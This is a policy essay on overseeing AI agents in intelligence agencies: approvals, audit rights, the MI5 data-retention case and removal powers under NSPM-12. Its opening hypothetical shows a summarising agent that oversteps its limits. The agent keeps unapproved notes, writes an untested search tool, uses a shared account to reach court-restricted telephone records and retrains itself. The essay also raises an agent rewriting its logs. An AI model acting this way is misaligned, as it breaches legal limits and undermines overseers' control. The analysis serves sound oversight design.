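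Suppose an intelligence office in the Defense Department runs an agent that summarises reports on arms smuggling. The law allows the office's staff to read these reports for foreign intelligence purposes. The agent's authorisation to operate covers one version of the model and one classified database, but not permanent storage. Analysts select the reports and ask for summaries. The supply contract forbids the office to train the model without the supplier's consent.

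Suppose an office uses an agent to summarise intelligence reports, and after a few weeks the agent starts saving notes in a folder for temporary files. Some notes record which summaries analysts liked, and others copy passages from reports. The technical approval no longer covers the system, because the approved version had no permanent storage. To fix this, the office could delete the notes and close the folder, or ask for approval of the new arrangement. The legal authorisation still covers the summaries, but the copied passages could break rules on how long the office may keep intelligence, because they could remain in the notes after the agency deletes the original reports.

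The staff who find the notes should tell the system's owner, who should tell the authorising official. The agency's lawyers need to know about the copied passages. Dated copies of the folder would prove when each note appeared. The office also needs a log of the notes the agent retrieved for each summary. Without one, an auditor could show that a misleading note existed but not that it had affected anyone's work.

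The agent then writes a search tool that covers the whole database, and uses it to add material from reports the analyst did not select. This exceeds the technical approval, because nobody tested the tool. It also exceeds the operational tasking. The analyst may not mind, but should know that the summary draws on other reports, if only to judge how reliable they are.

The Pentagon's September 2026 instruction on AI-assisted software would help here. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reports that the instruction treats AI-generated code as "unverified input", which must go through the same kinds of review and security tests as handwritten code before it joins the department's software. Development teams remain fully accountable for the code. The instruction is about teams that use AI to write software, so it may not have been written for an agent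 that writes a program and runs it a minute later. The office should follow it anyway, because otherwise the code that people supervise least would also get the weakest review.

The development team and the authorising official should both know about the tool. The team should keep the program's code, the date it was written, the version of the model that wrote it, and a log of each search and its results. The team can add these to the record of models and datasets that the instruction already requires.

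The search agent finds a shared account that also opens a second database, which holds telephone records. A court order allows staff to search these records only if they have documented grounds for suspicion. The agent's technical approval does not cover this connection, even if the agent never uses it. If it searches the records without documented grounds, it also breaches the court order. Its lawful access to other data does not excuse the breach, as in the NSA alert list case.

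The office must now also tell the officials responsible for each system, the agency's lawyers and, through the Department of Justice, the court. The second database's own access log is the best evidence of what happened, if the agent can't edit it. The history of the shared account's permissions would show how the agent got in. But investigators may be unable to tell the agent's searches from a staff member's when both use the same account. An agent should therefore have its own account, which staff can also close without locking anyone else out.

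If the agent starts an automated training run on 10,000 of its own summaries and the resulting model replaces the approved one, the old error rates no longer describe the system in use. The system's safety training may also have weakened, even if every summary was harmless. The technical approval therefore lapses for the whole model. The office has also broken the supplier's terms unless the supplier consented.

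The legal problem may also extend to the model. If some of the summaries used telephone records from the second database, information from those records may now affect the weights. Staff can't delete a record from a trained model as reliably as they can from a database, so they may have to discard the new version.

The authorising official and the lawyers need to know about the training run at once. The contract may also require the office to notify the supplier, though it might be unable to share the classified details. To prove the change, the office needs the training examples, a log of what started the run, and hashes of the weights from before and after it. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if the file changes. Comparing the hashes would prove that the weights had changed, but staff would have to give both versions the same test to find out what difference the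 change made.

An official who discovered all this could restrict the agent or remove it, but undoing only the latest change would not be enough. If staff restored the old weights but left the notes in place, the agent might read in them that searching the whole database had pleased analysts, and write the tool again. Staff would also need to find every report that had relied on the telephone records. The logs needed for this have to be stored where the agent can't change them, since an agent that can rewrite its own code may also be able to rewrite a log.

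No notice about the first two changes would have to go to anyone outside the department. Even the French duty to report modifications would not apply to this agent, because it summarises material the office already holds.

### Approving a range of changes in advance

If every change needed new approval, many useful systems could not run. An agent that saved 20 notes a day would need 20 decisions a day. If each decision took 30 days and the agent changed every week, each approval would be out of date by the time it was issued. Staff might respond by switching off useful features or not reporting small changes. Waiting for approval would also leave faults unrepaired for longer.

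Under Hegseth's counter-drone memo, the armed services may not repeat a safety review of the same system in the same use unless a material change creates new risk, according to ExecutiveGov. This rule is reasonable for a radar with a new mounting bracket, but it is harder to apply to a retrained model, because staff may not know whether the change has created a new risk until they have done the tests the rule is meant to avoid.

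It is better to approve a range of changes in advance, as the EU AI Act allows. For the summarising agent, the authorising official could let it keep notes about style but not copied text, and require every note to be deleted after 30 days. The agent could write tools that run in an isolated part of the network and only read the reports an analyst has selected. Staff could retrain the model on approved data and put the new version into service if it passed a fixed test. The agent could not start a training run itself, and the range would exclude changes to its accounts, databases or the text of its limits.

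Permissions should stay outside the range because the other limits depend on them. If an agent can give itself access to another database, the rule confining its tools to selected reports does little to restrict it. Network controls can block most such changes automatically, so officials do not have to rely on the agent to obey.

If the fixed test compares each new version only with the one before, many small declines can add up to a large one. Suppose the approved model gets 2% of summaries wrong, and each new version may be up to half a percentage point worse than the last. After eight new versions, the error rate could reach 6% even though every version passed. Comparing each version with the approved original would prevent this.

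The test must also be large enough to reveal a decline. A model with a 2% error rate will make about two errors in 100 test summaries, and one with a 4% rate will make about four, but that difference could easily be due to chance. With 5,000 summaries, the figures would be about 100 and 200, and the decline would be clear. People have to check those summaries, or at least a good sample of them, so even a range approved in advance requires continuing work.

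Some changes within the range will still cause trouble, such as adding two tools that are harmless separately but harmful in combination. An official can reduce this risk by setting an expiry date for the approval and having testers re-examine the whole system before renewing it. The range must also be specific. If it allowed any change "consistent with the agent's purpose", the office could justify the search tool, and perhaps the second database, since both help produce better summaries. The NSA read its court order in a similar way when it decided for itself what counted as archived data.

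This method suits a summarising tool better than an agent with broad duties, because an official can describe the acceptable changes to a summariser fairly completely. Nobody could list in advance all the programs that an agent planning cyber operations might usefully write, so the official would have to either approve a very wide range or require a person to review each new program before it runs. Reviewing each program is slower, but it is the safer choice until agencies have good evidence of how such agents change in use.

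## Audit rights: who may look inside, and who can refuse

Logs, test results and old versions of a model are useful for accountability only if someone outside the office that runs the system can see them. Britain, Canada, the Netherlands and the United States all give outside bodies a legal right to look. In the United States, though, the head of an agency can sometimes stop an audit. In any country, an auditor can miss a system the agency hasn't mentioned.

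### What an auditor needs

Suppose an analyst complains that a translation tool turned a joke into a threat last March, and that her agency then put the speaker under surveillance. An auditor would start with the agency's inventory of AI systems to learn which tool it used. The version history would show which model was running in March. The log should contain the original words, the translation and the name of whoever read it, and test results should show how often that version made similar mistakes. If the agency has kept a working copy of the old version, the auditor can enter the same words and see whether the error recurs. The log may show only that somebody opened the translation, so the auditor could interview staff to find out whether a linguist checked it before anyone acted on it.

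Auditors also need to choose for themselves which records to read. If 1% of an agent's 50,000 database searches lacked documented grounds, a random sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one such search. If the agency picked the 300, it could unintentionally miss every such search, for example by sampling only from its most experienced team.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) has a framework for auditing AI systems that covers their design, development, deployment and continuous monitoring. GAO has mostly promoted it to civilian agencies. *GAO Offers Framework for Responsible AI Use at VA* (Petersen, 2025), for example, describes testimony in which GAO promoted it to the Department of Veterans Affairs. Most of the framework would suit an intelligence agency too, since secrecy does not change what makes training data suitable or a test realistic.

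AI inventories are hard to use in an audit when they count use cases rather than systems. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report on the Pentagon, gives a total of 378 AI use cases as of February 2026, according to department officials. A use case is a scenario in which staff use AI. Maven, the Pentagon's program for finding objects in images and video, could serve many scenarios, and one scenario could involve several models. An auditor would need a list by model and version to find every place where a faulty model is running.

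An audit also needs a standard to judge the system against. The Pentagon's six tenets for responsible AI are a weak standard. Alissa Czyz, who directed the GAO review, described the document containing them as "a memo, right, at the end of the day", not a department instruction, according to KJZZ. GAO could therefore report that some projects did not align with the tenets, but not that anyone had broken a binding rule.

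### Inspectors general and the power to stop them

The inspector general of the intelligence community covers 18 American intelligence agencies and offices, many of which also have their own inspector general. The National Security Act gives the community's inspector general direct access to the information, people and facilities needed for the work. An agency cannot refuse merely because the material is classified or belongs to a compartment, a category of secrets open only to people on a list.

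However, the same act lets the director of national intelligence stop the inspector general from starting or completing an audit if the director considers this necessary to protect vital national security interests. The director must send the reasons to the congressional intelligence committees within seven days, and the inspector general can send comments. The head of the CIA has a similar power over that agency's inspector general. The defence secretary can stop the Pentagon's inspector general from conducting an audit that needs access to certain material, including operational plans and intelligence matters. An AI system on an intelligence network would nearly always involve intelligence matters, so the main restraint on the secretary is having to explain the decision to Congress.

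An agency may not need a formal prohibition to avoid an audit, because it can respond slowly instead. Christopher Fox, the intelligence community's inspector general, told a closed hearing of the House intelligence committee in June that agencies "control access to their own systems, personnel, and records" (*Statement for the Record*, 2026). He said that his office routinely met tactics of delay and denial.

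In January 2026 Fox received a whistleblower complaint about an agency's investigation of staff from another office. The law gave him 14 days to decide whether the complaint was urgent and credible. He asked several parts of the agency, including its inspector general, for their records. When one of Fox's investigators asked the inspector general's office whether it had any relevant reviews, it replied that it was unaware of any "responsive documents", although it had begun reviewing the matter eight days earlier. On the 14th day Fox had to decide without being confident that his team had the evidence it needed.

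In an earlier case, in June 2021, a contractor searched a database without authorisation and looked at the security profiles of 159 people. Fox's office had to coordinate with the FBI for 16 months before it could interview the contractor, who then stayed in the intelligence community for another 15 months. If an AI agent had made the searches, the agency could have updated or replaced it many times before anyone examined it.

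Fox was asking Congress for more power and staff, and his statement gives only his side of each dispute. None of his examples involved AI. But the account of the missing review is specific enough for the committee to check. He wants a team of criminal investigators who can preserve evidence and compel testimony, and explicit power to inspect all systems "without exceptions for novel technologies". The inspection power would be more useful for AI, because most of the evidence is in machines. But an agency could still delay each inspection request under a better-worded law, so a permanent read-only connection to the logs would help more than new wording.

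Inspectors general can also lose their jobs. On 24 January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 of them, including the Pentagon's, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice and detailed reasons that the law requires. Eight sued, and in September 2025 a federal judge ruled their dismissals unlawful but declined to reinstate them. Ten weeks before the dismissals, the Pentagon's inspector general had published *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024), which covered that office's governance and procurement of AI. The inspector general's office kept its legal powers after he left, but his successors know that they could lose the job over an unwelcome audit.

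### Bodies that work for Congress, and the privacy board

GAO can demand records from federal agencies and sue if one refuses, but it cannot sue over activities the president has designated as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. Under a 2011 directive from the director of national intelligence, agencies should cooperate with GAO but generally withhold information for reviews of core intelligence work, including collection operations and analytical techniques. An AI model that ranks intercepted messages is probably an analytical technique. GAO can therefore examine the Pentagon's AI more easily than the NSA's. Even at the Pentagon, its findings on ten AI projects came from a survey of officials, so they are evidence of what staff knew, not of how well the models worked.

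The two congressional intelligence committees have a broader right. The president must keep them "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities, and agencies must give them the information they request. Agencies do this with "due regard" for protecting sensitive sources and methods, so they can delay or narrow an answer. They cannot withhold information on the ground that giving it to the committees would be an unauthorised disclosure. The committees can also issue subpoenas and influence budgets, which gives agencies a reason to cooperate.

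For the most sensitive covert actions, the president can limit notice to the "Gang of Eight", the party leaders in both chambers and the senior members of the intelligence committees. Even this group relies on officials to inform it. Legis1, a site that follows Congress, reports that a whistleblower complaint from May 2025 did not reach the eight until 2 February 2026. Senator Mark Warner and Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrats on the two committees, demanded an explanation from the director of national intelligence. If an agency deleted an AI agent's logs after six months, a nine-month delay could make a complaint about that agent nearly useless.

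The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reviews counterterrorism programmes from outside the agencies. It can obtain records from across the executive branch and interview staff, but it has no legal right to information about covert action. An AI tool for tracking foreign warships would also be outside its remit because that is not counterterrorism. In January 2025 Trump removed the board's three Democratic members, which left one member and no quorum. One of the three, Edward Felten, was a computer scientist, so the board also lost someone who could have questioned engineers about a model without technical help.

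### Britain, the Netherlands and Canada

Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner has stronger access than these American bodies. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the intelligence agencies must provide the documents and information that the judicial commissioners require, and must help them, including by giving access to systems. The Act does not let an agency refuse because the material is secret. The commissioners must avoid harming national security or endangering an operation, but they decide for themselves whether an inspection would do so.

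The parliamentary Intelligence and Security Committee has weaker access. Ministers can withhold "sensitive information", such as details of sources, methods or operations, if they consider that national security requires it. They can also withhold information for other reasons, if they would properly refuse it to an ordinary select committee. The committee usually cannot examine an operation that is still running. It could therefore learn a good deal about MI5's policy on AI, but would struggle to inspect a model that MI5 was currently using to follow a suspect.

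In the Netherlands, the CTIVD supervises the intelligence services' operations and has direct access to the data they process. Ministers and staff must give it the information and help it asks for. The law gives ministers no veto like the British one. Ministers can keep secrets out of the published version of a CTIVD report, but the CTIVD will already have seen them.

Canada's National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA) can see any information relevant to its reviews that a federal department holds, including legal advice. The only information departments can withhold is Cabinet confidences, which are records of ministers' collective discussions. A model's logs and test results would not normally qualify, although a paper asking the Cabinet to approve the model might. NSIRA can also review national security work in every department, so it can examine a shared tool at each agency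 that uses it.

The French commission's permanent access to the surveillance algorithms is similar in strength but applies only to those algorithms.

### MI5's "technology environment"

MI5 broke the rules on personal data for more than four years even though its auditors had a legal right of access. The breaches occurred in a "technology environment" where the agency stored and analysed material obtained under warrants. British law required MI5 to destroy each copy once it no longer had a lawful reason to keep it, but in parts of the environment it had no effective process for reviewing and deleting what it held.

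The fullest public account is *(1) Liberty, (2) Privacy International* (2023), a judgment by the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, the court that hears complaints about British surveillance. The tribunal found that MI5 kept a "small proportion" of the material for too long. Privacy International, one of the two groups that brought the case, refers in its press release, *Press* (2023), to the data of millions of people. Both descriptions could be accurate, since a small share of a very large store can still include many people's data.

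In October 2010 an internal assessor gave the environment an interim security accreditation despite several risks rated high, including a lack of policies on how staff should use it. MI5 renewed the accreditation in March 2014, again with high risks outstanding. Like an American authorisation to operate, the accreditation meant that someone had accepted the risks of running the system, but it did not make the handling of the data lawful.

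Outside inspectors came close to finding the problem early. In August 2013, after Edward Snowden's disclosures about the NSA, the commissioner responsible for interception asked British agencies about "every generic database" that stored intercepted material. An inspection that November found that MI5 kept some material too long and deleted some inadequately. A year later, another inspection found that MI5's compliance was good. Eight days before that second inspection, MI5 had recorded in a minute that it was keeping a vast amount of data it did not need. The minute concerned the risk of incomplete disclosure in court cases, and MI5 did not yet treat the issue as a breach of its legal duties. The tribunal accepted that MI5 had answered the commissioner's questions properly given what it knew at the time.

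By January 2016 MI5 staff were writing about data in "ungoverned spaces", and MI5 later accepted that it should have told the commissioner in 2016. In October 2018 the executive board learned that the systems were not handling data lawfully. The same month, MI5 told the Home Office that it no longer needed to brief the commissioner because the risk had moved from red to amber. A board committee decided to inform him on 24 January 2019. A week later, MI5's deputy director general wrote to him that implementing the 2016 Act had "gone well so far". The commissioner received no notice of the problem until 21 February.

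Inspectors examined the environment from 18 to 22 March. On 5 April the commissioner, Sir Adrian Fulford, ruled that MI5 had undoubtedly held and handled data unlawfully. He also found that ministers and judges had granted warrants on an incomplete understanding of the facts. He in effect put MI5 into "special measures". His judges would probably refuse new warrants unless MI5 showed it would handle the material lawfully. In May MI5 reported possible problems in a second environment, some of which it had known about since 2016.

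Inspectors returned in April, June and September. By October 2019 they considered MI5's safeguards adequate, although MI5 had barely begun deleting old data. Computer Weekly's *Secret court asked to quash a decade of MI5 surveillance warrants* reports that in June 2020 MI5 told the commissioner it had found more material that it should no longer have kept, and that there was probably more still to find.

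On 30 January 2023 the tribunal held that MI5's failings had been serious from late 2014, and that the affected warrants issued from then until 5 April 2019 were unlawful. It found no evidence that officers had tried to hide the problem, but called the failure to disclose it sooner a serious misjudgement. It also criticised the Home Office, which had received reports of a "red" compliance risk from December 2016 but had not asked what the risk was. According to a government statement carried by Parallel Parliament (2023), the home secretaries acted unlawfully from December 2016 by approving warrants without making adequate enquiries.

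The tribunal refused to cancel the warrants or order MI5 to destroy the data it had kept unlawfully. It reasoned that MI5 had been entitled to collect the material, that identifying every affected warrant would be impractical, and that either order would be very damaging to national security. It awarded no compensation. Although the two groups won the case, the main practical change had come from the commissioner's inspections four years earlier.

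MI5's managers recorded the failure to delete data as a risk, which helped to hide the problem because the Home Office took this to mean that a breach might happen in future. The tribunal quoted a Canadian judge who had criticised the same habit in his country's intelligence service. He reasoned that managers can weigh a "high legal risk" against the benefits of an operation, but they have to stop an illegal activity. AI policies also rely heavily on the language of risk, so an auditor should ask whether each entry in a risk register describes something that may happen or is already happening.

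Once the inspectors knew where to look, they needed five days to confirm serious failings that general reviews had missed for years. The judgment does not describe the environment as AI, but if MI5 had trained a model on the data, the inspectors would also have needed the training records to trace the unlawfully kept material.

### Too few people to use the access

The Pentagon's weapons-testing office shows how quickly an auditor can lose the ability to use its powers. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to cut its authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30 and to end contractor support within seven days, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. Hegseth's memo projected savings of $300 million a year. The office issued six rounds of layoff notices between June and October, before a government-wide pause in November.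 Staffing later partly recovered.

In 2025 the office had 173 weapons programmes on its oversight list. That is almost six for each of its 30 civilian posts, compared with about 1.4 before the order, although military staff also do some of the work. The remaining staff told GAO (*Weapon Systems Testing*, 2026) that they had received more programmes, programmes in fields they did not know, or both. They thought this made it more likely that troops would receive weapons with undocumented faults.

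Two less visible cuts would especially damage an audit of AI. Halting one support contract disrupted the office's access to test data for about two months, and losing secure workspace made it harder to oversee classified work. Even an auditor with every necessary clearance may be unable to read a log without an approved room and computer. GAO also reported that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes. In June 2026 the office was still analysing how many people it needed.

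The Pentagon's responsible-AI division also matters to auditors, because it helps teach project teams the standards that auditors later apply. Only three of its ten posts were filled in February 2026. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) reports that 29 of 64 efforts in the department's responsible-AI plan were incomplete in April 2026. The council where the armed services and agencies discuss problems did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials said the division had been busy with other priorities, including guidance on generative AI. Four parts of the department told GAO that during this gap they had run into difficulties that closer collaboration could have eased.

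The Pentagon agreed to write a charter for the council and address the staffing shortage, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*. Agreeing is only a modest step, because earlier recommendations are still open. In 2023 GAO asked the department to set a timeline for identifying its AI workforce. The Pentagon partly agreed and planned to label the relevant jobs by September 2026, but GAO recorded that it had sent no further information by September 2025. Until the Pentagon finishes labelling them, an auditor cannot easily learn which staff understand a system well enough to answer questions about it.

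Reorganisation makes auditing harder because when duties move between offices, auditors have to find out who now holds the records before they can ask for them. The chief digital and AI office, which includes the responsible-AI division, has moved under the department's research chief. Soldier Systems (2026) carried an announcement that October about the Pentagon's Super Intelligence Office, which supports Maven and the department's main data platform.

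Fox's office is also small for its task. In its latest six-month reporting period, it completed 11 investigations, issued five audit and inspection reports, and received 1,177 new hotline contacts. At that rate, it would need almost two years to publish one report on each of the 18 agencies and offices it covers. In its report for the same period, the office requests criminal investigative authority (IC OIG, 2026), as Fox did in his testimony. Investigators with that authority could pursue misconduct faster, but the office would still need engineers to test a model.

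### Whether wide access endangers sources

Intelligence services have good reason to worry about who can see their systems. An AI agent's log may reveal whom a service suspects, which foreign networks it can read and what it has failed to discover. The questions analysts asked about one official could be enough to identify the informant in that official's office. Each additional reader is another person whom a hostile service could bribe or hack. Foreign partners also share material on condition that the recipient does not pass it on, and they may share less if they think auditors will read it.

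These reasons justify controlling how auditors work, but not keeping vetted auditors out. Auditors can hold the same clearances as the analysts and accept the same penalties for leaking. A service can let them work on its premises and read logs on its own network, so nobody has to copy the secrets, and it can record what they open. Partners' conditions are a real difficulty, but a state can tell its partners in advance that its overseers count as part of the recipient.

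Who may see the evidence is a separate question from how much of the results to publish. In the MI5 case, the tribunal put sensitive evidence and reasoning in a closed judgment and published an open one with many details removed. The public still learned that MI5 had broken the law, for how long, and what the commissioner had done about it.

Excluding auditors does not stop leaks. Fox describes a classified draft memo from late 2025 that an intelligence office shared with another agency's leadership. It spread to at least three more government bodies, and someone leaked its contents to the press. Fox says the memo had circulated through the executive branch's own channels. One case cannot show whether agencies or overseers leak more often, but an agency that shares a document so widely has a weak case for citing leak risk to refuse one more cleared reader.

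Auditors who work inside an agency's network also risk being watched by the agency. Senate staff investigating the CIA's interrogation programme used computers that the agency provided, and in 2014 the CIA's inspector general found that some CIA employees had improperly accessed the Senate side of the network. Auditors therefore need a workspace that the agency's managers cannot access, even if a security officer from outside the audited unit records what the auditors read.

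Inspectors also need to query the original logs themselves. An inspector who can use only a dashboard built by the agency will be misled by the agency's mistakes, as the American surveillance court was when the NSA gave it a figure from the wrong table. Direct access costs more to build and requires inspectors who can write database queries, but it lets them check whether the agency has described a system accurately.

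## Powers to restrict or remove a system

An auditor who finds that a system has exceeded its mandate usually cannot switch it off. The order to do so has to come from the system's commander or agency head, the authorising official, a government-wide security body, a court or regulator, or a legislature. A commander's instruction is the fastest of these orders and the easiest to undo, while a statute is usually the slowest and the hardest to undo. No state is publicly known to have removed an AI system from a classified network because the system had modified itself, so the evidence on how these powers would work comes from legal texts and from cases about other software.

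### An instruction from the person in charge

A commander or agency head can order staff to stop using a system on suspicion alone, or for any other lawful reason. *Title 44* of the U.S. Code also requires the head of an agency that runs a national security system to ensure that the system is protected in proportion to the harm that unauthorised access, use or modification would cause. An agency head who learns that an AI agent is using an account it should not have, and leaves the account open, may be failing in that duty.

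An instruction to stop a system can take effect within minutes if staff know which accounts to close. Telling analysts to stop using an agent is not enough, because the agent may keep running scheduled jobs. The person who gave the instruction often depends on the system's output, and can withdraw the instruction the same afternoon without telling anyone outside. It is therefore best used as a temporary measure until someone more independent can decide.

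In a large organisation, the person who runs a unit may not control its network. The U.S. Army (2025) gives Army Cyber Command authority to issue and enforce directions on how staff secure, configure, operate and maintain army networks. A unit commander can tell soldiers to stop using a tool, and Army Cyber Command can have a tool disconnected even if the commander wants to keep it.

### Withdrawing the authorisation to operate

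The authorising official can withdraw an authorisation to operate if the security risk is no longer acceptable. Grounds include an unapproved connection, a failed test or a missed deadline for fixing a known weakness. The official does not have to prove that the system has harmed anyone or broken a law. In the example of the agent that summarises intelligence reports, the unapproved notes folder could be enough to justify withdrawal.

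Under NIST's (2016) main guide to the Risk Management Framework, a denial of authorisation is a formal decision that prevents a new system from starting and requires a running one to stop. The authorising official can also restrict a system by issuing a narrower authorisation, such as one that lets an agent read selected reports but not save anything.

An official can sign a withdrawal within an hour, but agencies often prefer to repair a system while it keeps running, and the same weakness can persist through several audits. The U.S. Army issued *Denial of Authorization to Operate for Internal Controls Over Financial Reporting* (2025) because auditors had repeatedly reported some of the same critical cybersecurity weaknesses in its financial systems. The memorandum lists priority controls and sets immediate consequences for systems that fail to meet them.

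A similar rule would suit AI because the official would not have to argue with the system's owner each time. An agent could lose its authorisation automatically if its weights, tools or standing instructions no longer matched the approved copies, or if it stopped producing logs. Software can check these conditions every few minutes. The rule would need an exception for changes the official had approved in advance, or it would shut down systems that were working as intended.

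The same official can restore the authorisation once staff have fixed the problem. The agency head can also delegate the decision to another official, and nobody outside the agency has to agree to either step.

Although the decision is mainly about security, NIST's framework also lets officials consider risks to individuals, so an official could act against a secure system that was searching people's records unlawfully. But an agency lawyer who finds unlawful searches would be wise to tell the agency head as well as that official.

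A withdrawal covers one system in one setting. If five agencies run the same faulty agent, five officials have to learn of the fault and act on it.

### Government-wide directives under NSPM-12

*National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12*, which President Trump issued on 12 June 2026, allows a single order to apply to all five agencies. The memorandum sets cybersecurity policy for national security systems and mentions AI only in passing. It replaced a directive from 1990 and a memorandum from 2022, and re-established the Committee on National Security Systems.

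The committee has four members: the defence secretary, the director of national intelligence, the director of the White House budget office (OMB) and the director of the NSA. Each acts through a senior technology or security official, and a National Security Council staff official chairs the committee. The CIA director may only recommend an adviser to the members, so the CIA has no seat of its own when the committee decides about a CIA system.

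If the committee knows of or reasonably suspects an information security threat, vulnerability or risk, it may direct an agency to take "any lawful action" regarding the operation of a system. Agencies must comply, and the wording is broad enough to cover cutting off a database, restoring an older model or shutting the system down.

The NSA director may issue the same kind of order alone in an emergency, but under narrower conditions. There must be a substantial threat to the information security of national security systems, or intelligence that an adversary can and intends to target them. The emergency power explicitly covers systems that a contractor runs for an agency. National Law Review interprets this power as including orders for immediate operational changes.

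To have another agency's system switched off under this power, the NSA must send an order to the agency head through the agency's chief information officer or another designated official. The agency's staff, not the NSA, carry out the order, so the system keeps running if they are slow or don't know where the copies are.

Civilian agencies have a similar arrangement with more safeguards. Under the U.S. Code, the secretary of homeland security can issue emergency directives about civilian systems but not national security systems. The secretary must state the reasons for a directive and its duration, use the least intrusive means possible, keep the directive in force for the shortest practicable time and report to Congress each year. NSPM-12 has none of these requirements for its emergency directives. An agency would therefore find it harder to argue that an order under NSPM-12 was too broad,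 and Congress might not learn about it.

NSPM-12 also provides no appeal and no expiry date. In practice, an agency head who objected would have to persuade the NSA director or the committee to withdraw the order, or go to the president.

An emergency order could be issued the day someone finds a problem. The committee's speed depends on its procedures, which NSPM-12 required it to revise within 30 days. The committee can also remove systems slowly by changing a standard. ExecutiveGov's *NSA to Develop PQC Resources for National Security Systems* describes a committee policy on encryption designed to resist quantum computers. New commercial systems must support this encryption from 2027, and by 2030 agencies will phase out older systems that cannot run it.

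The committee had until 10 September 2026 to decide which of the NSA's standing cybersecurity directives to adopt as its own. The NSA then had to rescind its standing directives but kept its emergency ones. A few searches of public sources found no directives issued by the committee under NSPM-12. The committee may have issued some out of public view, since its guidance portal must also run on Secret and Top Secret networks.

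The committee can use its powers only if it learns about a problem. Agencies must keep an inventory of their national security systems and make it available to the NSA, but the inventory only has to include the number of systems. The committee could therefore know that an agency has 400 systems without knowing which of them contain an AI agent.

NSPM-12 also calls for new standards for reporting incidents. If the NSA, the committee and the agencies each took the full 60 days allowed for their part, agencies would update their policies around 9 December 2026. The standards will be much more useful for AI if unapproved changes that a system makes to itself count as incidents. In October, the NSA and other agencies advised organisations on how to prepare for and manage incidents related to "super intelligence", the administration's term for AI, but this advice does not oblige an agency to report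 anything (NSA, 2026).

### Whether a self-modifying agent meets the trigger

NSPM-12 relies on a section of Title 44 of the U.S. Code that uses the statutory definition of "information security", but the memorandum does not define the term itself. The statute defines it as protecting information and systems from "unauthorized access, use, disclosure, disruption, modification, or destruction". This definition does not require an attacker to be human or to come from outside.

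On this reading, several of the summarising agent's actions would give the committee grounds to intervene. Saving notes in an unapproved folder and replacing the approved model were unauthorised modifications, and using a shared account to reach the telephone records was unauthorised access. The committee can act on a reasonably suspected risk, without waiting for harm.

The NSA director would have a weaker case for an emergency order, because misplaced notes in one office are not a substantial threat to national security systems. The agent's access to the telephone records might be such a threat, especially if other agencies ran the same agent and it could find shared accounts on their networks too.

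The argument depends on the word "unauthorized", and an agency could reply that it had permitted the change. If the authorising official had approved notes and retraining in advance, a new version that passed its tests would be an authorised modification even if its summaries later proved worse. That is a good objection, and the official would have to respond to the errors by withdrawing or narrowing the approval.

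The agency's objection is much weaker if it argues only that an administrator had given the agent write access to the folder. That access made changes possible but did not authorise them, and the administrator had no power to widen the official's approval. However, the official could sign a new authorisation that covered the notes, and the agency could then argue that the ground for an order no longer existed. The committee would have to rely on a remaining vulnerability or risk, such as the agent's ability to open more folders.

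A secure system that breaks surveillance law is harder to fit into the definition. The NSA's alert list, which compared telephone records with unapproved numbers, involved no intruder and no altered software. The comparison could be called an unauthorised use of information, but NSPM-12 seems to address threats to systems rather than illegal searches by them. The statute defines an "incident" to include a violation of law, and the homeland security secretary's emergency power covers a "threat, vulnerability, or incident". NSPM-12 uses "risk" instead of "incident". The drafters may not have intended a difference, but an agency's lawyers could argue that there is one.

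Agencies can also object under Section 9 of NSPM-12, which states that the memorandum does not confer authority to interfere with the means and methods necessary for intelligence collection or covert action. This wording would strongly protect a model that chooses which signals to intercept. It would protect the summarising agent less, because that agent reads reports the agency has already collected.

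Section 9 also provides that measures to implement the memorandum must not "impede the conduct or support" of defence or intelligence activities. A literal reading is probably wrong, because shutting down any useful system impedes the work it supports, so the clause would protect the summarising agent and almost everything else. NSPM-12 explicitly covers defence and intelligence systems and requires the agencies that run them to obey directives, which would mean little if they could refuse every inconvenient one. A better reading is that an order should disrupt operations no more than the threat requires. But the agency's own lawyers would apply the clause first, and NSPM-12 has no procedure for settling a disagreement.

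The simplest fix would be to add a trigger based on reasonable suspicion that a system has acted outside its approved purpose, data, actions or version. It would fit well in the policy on AI in national security systems that the White House ordered in NSPM-11. The drafters would still have to decide whether the trigger applied to collection systems, which are among those that can intrude most on privacy.

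### When the NSA runs the system

If the agent belongs to the NSA, the director who may issue an emergency order is also the agency head who must obey it. NSPM-12 contains no rule for this conflict. The NSA also assesses the security of national security systems across the government, staffs the committee's secretariat and holds one of the committee's four seats.

The defence secretary can also order removal without using NSPM-12, because the NSA is part of the Defense Department. The president could order it too. The committee could also act through its chair and other members, and the chief information officers of the Pentagon and the intelligence community jointly oversee the secretariat. If the agent uses data covered by a court order, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court can restrict that use.

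These people have the authority to restrict or remove a system, but they would probably depend on the NSA to explain what its system had done. In the alert list case, even the NSA had not fully understood its system. The committee's chair would need a few engineers with security clearances who do not work for the NSA and can read the system's logs. Without them, the committee would have to vote on removing the system using evidence from the agency that wanted to keep it.

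### Orders from courts and oversight bodies

A court or an independent regulator can stop an activity that the agency, and sometimes the whole government, wants to continue. These bodies usually act on breaches of law, so they can deal with cases that a cybersecurity directive doesn't suit. But their powers often cover the activity or the data rather than the software.

In March 2009 the American surveillance court barred the NSA from most uses of the telephone records but did not order it to remove any tool. The court acted 46 days after the Justice Department first reported the breach. To have the restriction lifted, the government could have appealed to a special court of review or convinced the judge that it had fixed the programme. The court has power only over surveillance under the laws it administers, so it could do little about an AI agent that used only material collected under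 the president's own authority.

The Dutch regulator, the CTIVD, has a more direct power over operations. Under the temporary act of 2024, which covers investigations into countries with hostile cyber programmes, it can examine an operation while it is running, without waiting for a complaint. If it finds the operation unlawful, it can order the service to stop and destroy the data. The minister can appeal to the Council of State, the country's highest administrative court.

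Outside the temporary act, a minister can reject the recommendations in the CTIVD's supervisory reports, but its complaints department can make binding decisions. In June 2022 the digital rights group Bits of Freedom won a complaint about large datasets that the Dutch services had kept too long, and the department ordered the services to destroy the data.

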